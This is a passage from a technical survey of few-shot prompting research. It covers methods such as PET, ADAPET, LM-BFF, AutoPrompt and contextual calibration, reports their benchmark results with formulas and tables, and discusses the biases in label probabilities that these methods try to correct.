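The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is somewhat unfair, because PET also uses thousands of unlabelled texts. To test whether this explained the gain, Schick and Schütze gave RoBERTa extra pretraining on the unlabelled Yelp reviews before ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy improved but stayed clearly below PET's. They also compared PET with two other methods that use unlabelled text, UDA and MixText, on a smaller RoBERTa. With ten labelled Yelp reviews, UDA scored 27.3% and MixText 20.4%, compared with 48.8% for PET, even though Schick and Schütze chose the training length that gave UDA and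 MixText their best results on the test set. The cloze question therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

PET's performance depends on the choice of label words. With 50 labelled MNLI pairs, it scored 63.9% with hand-picked words and 52.6% with words from an automatic search. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.6%.

### Small models against GPT-3

After GPT-3 appeared, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, tested PET on SuperGLUE with 32 labelled examples per task, the same number that Brown and colleagues had put in GPT-3's prompts. Their base model was ALBERT, a masked model with 223 million weights. GPT-3 is 785 times larger.

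Some SuperGLUE answers take more than one token, so "It's Not Just Size That Matters" extends PET to handle several blanks. If the tokenizer splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble", the template gets two blanks. The program first fills in the piece to which the model assigns the higher probability. It then gets the probability of the other piece with that blank filled in, and multiplies the two probabilities.

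PET averaged 74.0 on the test set and iPET 75.4, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3. A GPT-3 model of roughly ALBERT's size scored about 18 points lower than PET on the development set. T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, had scored 89.3 after training on the full datasets, far above all of the few-shot systems.

Unlike GPT-3, PET needed weight updates and unlabelled text. The weight updates were essential. Schick and Schütze tested this on XLNet, because ALBERT can't fit 32 demonstrations into its window. XLNet scored 56.3% on CommitmentBank with the examples in its prompt and its weights fixed, and 88.7% with PET. Training without cloze questions wasn't enough either. On three of the tasks, ALBERT averaged 43.0 with ordinary fine-tuning on the 32 examples, 38.5 with cloze questions and no training, and 66.6 with PET.

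The unlabelled text, up to 20,000 items per task, mattered less. When Schick and Schütze skipped the final classifier and used the averaged models directly, the average on the same three tasks rose to 68.0. Unlabelled text is needed only to compress these models into one or to run iPET.

A lead of two to four points over GPT-3 is fragile, however. Three different random sets of 32 examples gave averages of 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 on those tasks, while GPT-3 scored 65.4. Replacing ALBERT with RoBERTa lowered the score by eight points. Schick and Schütze chose ALBERT because it was the best masked model on SuperGLUE when trained on the full training sets, so their choice relied on a good deal of labelled data. Still, ALBERT is so much smaller than GPT-3 that even a tie would have been a striking result.

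Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did badly at comparing two texts because it reads only from left to right. GPT-2 has the same limitation, and when Schick and Schütze used PET on it, it did much worse than either masked model, though it was also pretrained on different data. But even with a masked model, which uses the context on both sides, PET scored 50.7% and iPET 49.3% at telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, about the same as GPT-3's 49.4%.

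Small models could also catch up with GPT-3 only on certain kinds of task. Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, fine-tuned versions of T5 on 32 to 2,048 prompted examples. With 512 examples, a version with 800 million weights scored 79.1% on RTE, compared with GPT-3's 72.9%, and 82.5% on BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes/no questions about a passage, compared with GPT-3's 77.5%. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, the same model got 12.1% right with 512 examples and 10.7% with 2,048, while GPT-3 got 71.2%. A few hundred examples can teach a model how to choose between "yes" and "no", but they can't supply facts it never stored. When Kirstain and colleagues removed the answer choices from multiple-choice questions, extra examples stopped helping there too.

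### Doing without unlabelled text

In *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) pointed out that unlabelled text isn't always easy to get. For BoolQ, people had to find suitable pairs of questions and articles before anyone could label them. Their method, ADAPET, uses only the 32 labelled examples and gets more from each by changing the loss.

PET's softmax covers only the label words, so its label loss takes no account of the rest of the vocabulary. ADAPET uses each label word's probability *p* over the whole vocabulary, raises it for the correct word and lowers it for the wrong ones:

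$$L_D=-\log p(y^{*}\mid x)-\sum_{y\neq y^{*}}\log\bigl(1-p(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

In the earlier example, "terrible" had a probability of 0.022 over the whole vocabulary and "great" had 0.003. PET's loss on this example is 0.13, so there is little left to learn. ADAPET's loss is 3.82, nearly all of it because "terrible" is still an unlikely word for the blank.

ADAPET also trains the model to predict the text from the label. In one example, the premise is "Oil prices fall back" and the hypothesis is "Oil prices rise", so the right word for the blank is "No". ADAPET fills the blank and hides a random word of the text. Training then raises the probability of the hidden word if the blank was filled with "No" and lowers it if the blank was filled with "Yes". In a shorter training run, ADAPET scored 75.1% on RTE with this exercise and 64.3% without it.

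ADAPET averaged 76.0 on the SuperGLUE test set, 0.6 points above iPET. This small lead is hard to interpret because Tam and colleagues used the full labelled development set to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the method relied on more than 32 labelled examples. The more informative result is that ADAPET roughly matched iPET with a single model per task, while iPET used many models and thousands of unlabelled texts.

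### Automatic prompts

PET still requires a person to write the templates. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, had T5 write them instead. T5's pretraining consists of filling gaps of any length, so it can supply the words around a label word. Their method, LM-BFF, takes each labelled film review, adds the label word ("great" or "terrible") and puts a gap on either side of it. It then searches for the filler text with the highest total probability over all the training examples:

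$$\sum_{(x,\,y)}\log P_{\text{T5}}(\text{template}\mid x,\,y)$$

The search returns many candidate templates. LM-BFF fine-tunes RoBERTa-large with each one and keeps the template that does best on a development set no larger than the training set. For film reviews, its best templates included "A ___ one" and "All in all ___".

Gao and colleagues used 16 training examples per label and averaged their results over five random draws of those examples. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. SST-2 contains favourable and unfavourable sentences from film reviews, SNLI is an older NLI dataset, and TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for.

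| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Hand-written template | T5's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.4 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| SNLI | 48.4 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| RTE | 54.4 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| TREC | 88.8 | 84.8 | 88.2 |

T5's templates were about as good as the hand-written ones, and better on some tasks where people had no obvious wording. Neither kind helped on TREC. On CoLA, where the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, both did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues suggested this was because ungrammatical sentences are too unlike the pretraining text. They also said the method suits tasks with short inputs and few labels that fit naturally into a blank.

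"Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners" also tested GPT-3's approach on RoBERTa, putting 32 demonstrations in the prompt and leaving the weights fixed. Accuracy on SST-2 rose only from 83.6% with no demonstrations to 84.8%, and on some tasks it fell. Demonstrations helped more when combined with fine-tuning, using one example per label chosen from those most similar to the input. On SNLI, adding them to fine-tuning raised accuracy from 77.2% to 79.7%.

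Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, kept the weights fixed and searched for the prompt itself. Their template has a few slots for "trigger" tokens, which are the same for every input and begin as mask markers. For each slot, the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the slot's vector would most increase the probability of the correct labels. It then scores every token *w* in the vocabulary by how far its own vector **e**<sub>w</sub> points in that direction:

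$$\text{score}(w)=\mathbf{e}_w^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x)$$

This is only an estimate, so the program tries the 10 or 100 highest-scoring tokens and keeps the best. A similar procedure picks several label words for each label.

The best prompt for RoBERTa on SST-2 was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___". It scored 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for "this movie was ___" with sensible label words. With prompts from Shin and colleagues, BERT-type models also got 43.3% of LAMA facts right, up from 34.1% with the best earlier single-prompt method. This supports Petroni and colleagues' view that hand-written templates had retrieved only some of what such models store.

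Shin and colleagues concluded that masked models already have a strong knowledge of sentiment before any fine-tuning. The search used the whole labelled training set, however, and The Gradient's *Prompting*, an overview from a member of the LM-BFF team, left open whether such prompts recall knowledge or are just another way to fit the data. A handful of tokens can't hold much information about thousands of reviews, so pretraining must have supplied most of the ability. The search still needed a good deal of data to work well. With 10 to 1,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning did better on sentiment, though AutoPrompt sometimes did better on NLI. (These are corrected results, because the conference version had a bug.)

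A model turns each token into a vector before processing it, so a search for prompts can also use vectors that match no real word. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few extra vectors, called a "soft prompt", in front of the input and trained only those. For the largest T5, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers, whereas fine-tuning produces a new copy of 11 billion weights for every task. On SuperGLUE with the full training sets, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning only at that largest size. Lester and colleagues found the trained vectors hard to interpret, though those that began as label words usually stayed near them. The Gradient knew of no paper showing that soft prompts alone work very well with few examples. Soft prompts are better understood as a kind of fine-tuning that trains few parameters,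 which is how *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) classifies them. Research on them continued with papers such as *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026).

### How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

PET's results combine the effect of the cloze question with those of unlabelled text and averaging over models. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the cloze question alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the same labelled examples with a cloze question and with a new output layer, starting from ten examples and going up to the full dataset. They then compared how many examples each method needed to reach the same accuracy. If the cloze question gets to 70% with 200 examples and the new layer needs 900, the prompt is worth 700 examples at that level. Their estimate averages this difference over the accuracies from *a* to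 *b* that both methods reach:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \bigl(n_{\text{layer}}(y)-n_{\text{prompt}}(y)\bigr)\,dy$$

Here *n*(*y*) is the number of examples a method needs to reach accuracy *y*. In a control experiment, Le Scao and Rush replaced label words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so that the words revealed nothing about the task.

| Dataset | Advantage of the prompt over a new output layer | Advantage of real label words over first names |
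|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 | 150 |
| BoolQ | 752 | 299 |
| RTE | 282 | 404 |
| CommitmentBank | 90 | 78 |
| Word senses (WiC) | −424 | −354 |

Accuracy on MNLI rises slowly once there are thousands of examples, so a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a very large number of examples. Le Scao and Rush noted that on large datasets the prompt added less to accuracy than the number of examples suggests. On the word-sense task, the prompt hurt performance.

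On MNLI, using real label words instead of first names was worth only 150 more training examples, with an uncertainty of about 250. Most of the prompt's value there can't have come from the meaning of "yes" and "no". It may have come from the template's wording or from reusing the layer that filled blanks in pretraining, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. On CommitmentBank, which has only about 250 training examples, using first names removed most of the prompt's benefit. A model needs plenty of data to learn that "Mary" stands for entailment, so with little data it depends on what the label words already mean.

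The LM-BFF experiments fit this pattern. With 16 examples per label on SST-2 and the template "It was ___", Gao and colleagues got these accuracies:

| Word for positive / word for negative | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 |
| cat / dog | 91.5 |
| dog / cat | 86.2 |
| terrible / great | 83.2 |

Reversing the natural words lowered accuracy by more than nine points, so their meaning clearly affected the result. But 32 examples were enough to teach RoBERTa that "terrible" meant a good review, with accuracy no worse than the 81.4% of ordinary fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues could not explain why "cat" worked better than "dog" as the label for positive reviews. On SNLI, a harder task, assigning the label words to the wrong classes lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 60.6%.

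### A masked model that follows instructions

PET and its successors train a model again for every new task. In *It's All in The [MASK]*, Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) trained a masked model once on many tasks so that it could do others zero-shot. They started with ModernBERT-Large, a model with 395 million weights that has a newer design and more varied pretraining data than RoBERTa.

They trained on FLAN, a large collection of datasets phrased as instructions. They kept only examples with a one-token answer, because a masked model fills all its blanks at once and several blanks could bias it towards long answers. This left 120 million of the 396 million examples, and limiting the number from each dataset reduced the total to 20 million. At test time, the prompt gives an instruction, the text and a list of choices, and ends with a blank. The answer is often just a letter, such as "B",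 whose meaning depends on the list.

The resulting model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, scored 43.06% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four choices per question. That is good for its size, since two left-to-right models of similar size scored 35.8% and 33.7%, and Llama 3.2, with about a billion weights, scored 45.83%. But it is not a high score, since Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, got 59.67%. RoBERTa-large scored 33.11% after the same instruction training, and Clavié and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ModernBERT's larger and more varied pretraining data.

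They also fine-tuned the model on seven full datasets, where it averaged 84.67%, compared with 84.39% for ModernBERT with a new output layer. The new layer was ahead by a tenth of a point on AG News. As with PET, the choice between a cloze question and a new layer made little difference once labelled data was plentiful.

Part of the MMLU score came from a mistake. Like Schick and Schütze, Clavié and colleagues were worried about forgetting, so they made a fifth of the training examples ordinary text with random words hidden. A bug set the correct answer for every hidden word to the mask marker itself. The model soon learned to give this answer every time, after which these examples had almost nothing to teach it. Clavié and colleagues fixed the bug and compared three versions:

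| Training examples | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 37.07 |
| Instructions and ordinary hidden words | 41.83 |
| Instructions and mislabelled hidden words | 43.06 |

The mislabelled version did better again when they repeated the comparison with other random seeds. They suggested that the useless examples work like dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from fitting the data too closely, but they did not test this. Restoring real words can't be the whole reason that the extra examples helped, because the model gained more from examples with no real words to restore.

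## 2021: Unstable accuracy and biased label probabilities

PET trains on several templates at once, so a poor one does limited harm. People who prompted GPT-3 with its weights fixed had no such protection, and in 2021 several groups found that its accuracy could swing widely with small changes to the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights by putting four labelled film-review sentences from SST-2 in its prompt. Changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With just two demonstrations, a complaint about a Disney sequel followed by praise for a quiet film, the model scored 88.5%, but it scored 51.3% when they were swapped.

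Adding demonstrations didn't reliably help. The spread in accuracy was still wide with 16 demonstrations. On DBPedia, where the model sorts short descriptions into 14 classes such as company, artist and book, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

### Three label biases

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to three biases in the probabilities of the labels.

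The first is majority label bias, in which the model favors the label most common in the demonstrations. This explains why a single demonstration can lower accuracy, since the model often repeats its label. On LAMA's factual questions, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from one of the four demonstrations, although this was correct only 24.7% of the time.

Recency bias is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. It can outweigh the bias towards the most frequent label. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative.

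Common token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the pretraining text. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of each class, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a label's name correlated with how often the model chose it (r = 0.67).

The biases mostly shifted the probabilities up or down for all reviews. With one prompt, the model gave "positive" a high probability for nearly every review, but a higher one for the reviews that were positive. Raising the cut-off for labelling a review positive from the usual 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

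### Contextual calibration

Finding the right cut-off normally requires labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated it by replacing the test input with "N/A" and leaving the rest of the prompt, including the demonstrations, unchanged. With two labels, an unbiased model should then give each a probability of 50%. In their example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

To see how this yields a correction, suppose the prompt multiplies the probability of each label *l* by a factor *b*(*l*) that is the same for every input *x*. If *r* is the probability without bias, the model's probability is

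$$p(l\mid x)=\frac{b(l)\,r(l\mid x)}{\sum_{l'} b(l')\,r(l'\mid x)}$$

An empty input contains no evidence, so *r* is equal for all labels and *p*(*l* | empty) is proportional to *b*(*l*). Dividing by it cancels the bias, and renormalising makes the results add up to one:

$$q(l\mid x)=\frac{p(l\mid x)/p(l\mid \text{empty})}{\sum_{l'} p(l'\mid x)/p(l'\mid \text{empty})}$$

Suppose the empty input gives positive 0.7 and negative 0.3, and a review gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for negative. Dividing each by their sum, 2.190, gives corrected probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from positive to negative because the review made "positive" less likely than the empty input did. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to its probability on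 the empty input, here 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues called this contextual calibration because the bias depends on the prompt and must be measured for each one. In practice they averaged the probabilities from "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five random sets of four demonstrations.

| Dataset | 2.7 billion weights | Corrected | 175 billion weights | Corrected |
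|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| TREC | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| CommitmentBank | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| SST-2 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |

These gains are large, and the correction requires only a few lines of code and no extra labels. On AG News without demonstrations, the corrected small model scored 63.2%, compared with 43.9% for the uncorrected large one. The correction also made the large model's accuracy on AG News much steadier, reducing the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 points to 1.3. It made little difference where the model was already accurate. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, the large model scored 95.6% before the correction and 95.3% after.

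The method's weak point is that it gives no way to tell in advance which empty input is neutral. With one demonstration on SST-2, the small model scored 66.5% uncorrected. Using the word "the" as the empty input raised this only to 69.1%, while a string of random letters raised it to 79.3%.

### The order of the demonstrations

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied the order of demonstrations more closely. They tested all 24 possible orders of four demonstrations, using five random sets, on GPT-2 models of four sizes and on GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. For the largest GPT-3, they could afford to test only 12 orders of two sets.

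On SST-2, larger models weren't always steadier. The 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 averaged 66.8% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and the small GPT-3 averaged 78.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.6. But on Subj, where the model must tell subjective from objective sentences, even the largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

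People also couldn't rely on an order that worked well on one model to work on another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next-largest. The rankings of the 24 orders on the smaller and the largest GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The sequence of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, had no consistent effect across models either. This suggests that recency bias was not the whole explanation, since it should have made similar sequences do badly on every model.

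Most of the bad orders did have one thing in common, which was that the model gave nearly every input the same label. Contextual calibration raised accuracy in these cases but left a wide spread between orders. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to pick a good order without labels. They had the model continue each of the 24 prompts, so that it wrote new inputs in the style of the demonstrations. They threw away the labels it wrote, since these might be wrong, and pooled the inputs into a "probing set". Then they had the model label the whole set using each order. If *f*(*l*) is the share of inputs that get label *l*, the score of an order is the entropy of these shares:

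$$\text{GlobalE}=-\sum_{l} f(l)\log f(l)$$

An order that leads the model to split 24 generated reviews evenly between two labels gets the maximum score of 0.69, while one that leads to a 22 to 2 split scores 0.29. Lu and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring orders. A second measure, LocalE, averages the entropy of the model's probabilities for each input, so it penalises orders that make the model very confident about every input.

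Across eleven datasets, GlobalE improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms and LocalE by 9.6%. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, the four orders chosen by GlobalE had an average accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 66.8% for all orders. The four best orders, picked with validation labels, averaged 86.1%. Holding out two of the four demonstrations to test orders of the other two gave only 71.4%.

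GlobalE assumes that a good prompt produces answers spread evenly across the labels. This suited the experiment, since eight of the eleven datasets were balanced, but it would be a poor guide for a task where only one message in a hundred is fraudulent. Order was still a problem in 2025, when *Order Matters* compared its effect with that of choosing different demonstrations and found it difficult to identify orders that work well in general.

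### Synonyms that share an answer's probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described another problem, in which a correct phrase loses probability to synonyms that aren't among the choices. One example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the choices are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give "bathtub" the highest probability, which leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and a wrong choice with fewer synonyms can then score higher. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

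Their remedy is close to a rule that Brown and colleagues had used on three datasets, which divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:". Holtzman and colleagues instead used a lead-in fitted to each task, usually the last few words of the prompt, such as "because" for "The bar closed because". They called the logarithm of this ratio domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI) and compared it with other scoring rules on 16 datasets or parts of datasets.

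PMI differs from contextual calibration mainly in that it works when every question has its own list of answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured one bias for a fixed set of labels.

The largest GPT-3 got these accuracies without demonstrations, in per cent:

| Dataset | Total likelihood | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
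| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI was best or tied for best on ten of the 16, so it was the safest single choice, but it was a bad choice for some tasks. In HellaSwag, for example, the model picks the ending of a passage, and many wrong endings are odd sentences even when read alone. An ending's probability without the passage is therefore useful evidence, but PMI divides it out.

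It is less clear that competition between synonyms explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Normally the model compares "it was crowded" with "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because". They reversed the questions so that the model compared "It was crowded so" with "It was 3 AM so" as openings to "the bar closed". The model then scores the same words for both choices, so synonyms can't compete. The researchers concluded that competition was the main cause of the other methods' lower scores.

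Their figures for GPT-3 don't support this very well. Averaged over its four sizes, plain likelihood scored about 77% on both the original and the reversed questions, while PMI scored 81% on the originals. Reversing the questions removed the competition, so it should have raised the score, unless the less natural wording cancelled the gain. PMI may have helped mainly by correcting for phrases that are common anyway.

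*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes when counting synonyms can't change which answer choice ranks first. If the two leading choices have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, answers outside the given choices have at most 0.10 in total. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second choice, its probability would rise only to 0.40.

### True few-shot learning

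Contextual calibration and the two entropy scores need no labelled data beyond the demonstrations. Much of the earlier work picked prompts using a large labelled set, an approach called "tuned" few-shot learning by Perez and colleagues. They measured what happens without that set.

They used nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 up to the largest GPT-3, and the 41 relations in LAMA. For each relation they had five solved examples and about a dozen templates. They first chose a template by cross-validation. They left out one example, put the other four in the prompt and checked the probability the model gave the missing answer. They repeated this for every example and every order, and kept the template with the best average. A second method, minimum description length, scores each example using only those before it.

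Templates chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best one. They were better than a random template on average, but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. Across model sizes, it also had about a 27% chance of choosing a template that scored roughly 13 points below the average one. For the smaller models, forty examples gave no clear improvement over five.

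Some of the 5 to 7 points is probably luck. Perez and colleagues identified the best template by its accuracy on about 120 test examples per relation, and the highest of a dozen noisy scores tends to overstate a template's true accuracy. This bias doesn't affect the comparison with random choice, which is the more worrying result for someone who has five examples and doesn't know which prompt to use.

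Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, whose lead over iPET had depended on the full development set. When they chose just two training settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples, ADAPET averaged 73.0 on SuperGLUE's development data, compared with 77.2 for the best settings and 73.9 for random ones. The cross-validated score was below those of PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), though they didn't test those two the same way. They recommended that researchers count every labelled example used for any decision and report all the prompts they tried.

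PET's inventors replied that users needn't find the best prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) wrote 23 templates for each of three datasets and trained PET on all of them, with 10 or 100 labelled examples and no development set. PET did better than the best single template every time. It still performed well when more than half of the templates were nonsense, with random words around the text and random label words, and four good templates did nearly as well as 23. This helps people who can fine-tune a model, but not those choosing a prompt for a model with fixed weights. Schick and Schütze had also developed PET on the same three datasets, so its default settings may already have suited them.

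### RAFT

A fairer test needs new tasks and hidden answers. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021), in *RAFT*, collected 11 classification tasks with practical uses. One is to decide whether a sentence from a medical case report describes a harmful drug effect. Others involve judging whether a clause in a website's terms of service may be unfair, or identifying which of 77 kinds of request a bank customer is making. Each task comes with the instructions that human annotators would get and 50 labelled examples drawn at random. Researchers can submit answers to the test items for scoring at most once a week. The answers for nine of the tasks are public elsewhere, so the test still relies partly on researchers' honesty.

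The scores are F1, averaged over the labels and then the tasks, from 0 to 100:

| System | Average | 77 bank requests |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 73.5 | 60.7 |
| PET | 69.6 | 59.3 |
| GPT-3 with demonstrations | 62.7 | 29.9 |
| Decision trees on word counts (AdaBoost) | 51.4 | 2.3 |
| Always the commonest label | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 without demonstrations | 29.2 | 0.0 |

Alex and colleagues gave GPT-3 each task's instructions and the examples most similar to the text being classified, and used cross-validation on the 50 labelled examples to choose how many to include. GPT-3 still did worse than the crowd workers on eight of the 11 tasks. It had the most trouble with long texts and large numbers of labels, partly because its context window was limited to 2,048 tokens. In the zero-shot setting, it did worse than a rule that ignores the text.

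The crowd workers were not experts, and their scores were a low standard for comparison on some tasks. GPT-3 beat them at identifying legal statements that overturn an earlier decision. Schick and Schütze reported that PET came close to the workers on seven tasks, but one of these was deciding which papers to include in a research review. On that task, PET scored 49.3, the same as always choosing the most common label, and the workers scored 46.8.

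PET's result is still good evidence for Schick and Schütze's reply, because they had no test labels to tune on. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported 75.8 for T-Few, the first method to score higher than the crowd workers. Like PET, T-Few trains on the 50 examples.

### Later corrections

Later methods also divide out a bias but estimate it differently. Domain-context calibration, from *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), replaces "N/A" with empty inputs made for the task, because a field's vocabulary can favour a label. According to *Beyond Performance* (2024), it averages the model's probabilities over 20 such inputs. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the model's label probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and treats the average as the bias.

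Two papers from 2025 address cases that the original correction handles badly. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* extends the correction to labels of several tokens. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* points out that one fixed correction can't be right for every input if the bias varies between inputs, but that measuring the bias separately for each input takes a lot of computation.

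Newer models of moderate size still have this problem. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested two ordinary left-to-right models, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, and three diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps. All five had 8 or 9 billion weights. With eight demonstrations that alternated between positive and negative, Llama-3 answered "positive" for 91% of inputs and Qwen3.5 for 88%, although half the inputs were negative. Majority label bias can't explain this, because the labels were balanced, and recency bias should have favored "negative", the label of the last demonstration.

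Guo and Yuan tried 20 pairs of label words, some with no connection to the task. With "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" every time. In 33 of 45 cases where a model got stuck on one word, it was already biased toward that word before it was given any demonstrations, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models favour certain label words. But the more common word dominated in only 7 of 14 cases where one was much more frequent than the other, which is evidence against word frequency as the general reason for the bias.

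They then tried the corrections on 45 collapsed cases. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them and a version of PMI repaired 4. Batch calibration restored a balance between the labels in all 45, but subtracting the batch average from a balanced test set more or less guarantees this. Accuracy, which is a better measure, recovered in 36. In the other nine, the corrected probabilities held no usable information about the input, and no correction of this kind worked on eight of them. Like GlobalE, batch calibration may mislead when the true labels are very uneven.

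In statistics, "calibration" also means that answers given with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. Fixing a label bias doesn't ensure this. *The Silent Vote* (2026) argues that the usual step of ignoring all words except the labels and renormalising makes models look too confident. In the review of the cold soup, for example, "terrible" had a probability of 0.88 after renormalising but only 0.022 before. The paper instead adds up the probabilities of related words.

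Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, used the demonstrations to estimate how likely a model's next answer is to be right. As the model processes the demonstrations in turn, its prediction for each can be compared with the known label. The researchers trained a small network on such records from three models and ten tasks. On new tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model not used in the training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.2% to 4.5%. This makes it easier to decide which answers a person should check, but it doesn't change the answers, so it doesn't correct a model's bias toward "positive".

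### When a model returns only text

Most of these corrections need numbers that a user of a commercial model may not get.

| Method | What it needs | Works with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities for the input and an empty input | No |
| PMI | The probability of each listed answer, with and without the question | No |
| Batch calibration | Label probabilities for many inputs | No |
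| LocalE | Label probabilities for generated inputs | No |
| GlobalE | Predicted labels for generated inputs | Yes |

A user could estimate the missing probabilities by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers, but this multiplies the cost and reveals little if the model gives the same answer every time. The simplest check doesn't need these probabilities. The user can send "N/A" in place of the input, or count the labels over a few hundred real inputs, to see whether one answer dominates. This can expose a bad prompt but can't correct the answers.

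Researchers regularly use the 2021 corrections when they have access to the probabilities. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to three question sets, including CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and normalises by length on others. This follows *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, which compared the scoring rules and found that the best one depends on the dataset. PMI worked best for two-thirds of the models on one dataset and for none on another. Such scoring matters most for small base models. *OLMoE* (2024) explains that these models need questions in cloze form, while larger ones can choose from a lettered list.

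Later papers also use contextual calibration outside its original setting. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies it separately to each order in which a prompt lists the labels. *Zero-MELO* (2026), which classifies small gestures in video, uses a masked clip as the empty input. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses Zhao and colleagues' three empty inputs unchanged, as a baseline for a newer method.

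For models trained to follow instructions, though, the probability of the first token may be the wrong thing to correct. Such a model can start with "Sure" or decline to answer, whatever probabilities it gives the letters A to D. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability with the model's written answer and found that they often disagreed. The written answers also depended less on the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust than first-token answers, except in one model whose first token usually matched its text, where both were about equally robust.

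## 2021: Fine-tuning on many instructed tasks, FLAN and T0

Calibration and careful ordering of demonstrations leave a model's weights unchanged. In 2021, several groups instead fine-tuned a single model on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, then tested it on other tasks. This method, called instruction tuning, could help by training the model on prompts that pair a request with a short answer, which are rare in ordinary text. It may also teach skills that carry over to new tasks. Only the second effect is transfer in a strong sense, and a single test score can't separate it from the first.

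### Natural Instructions

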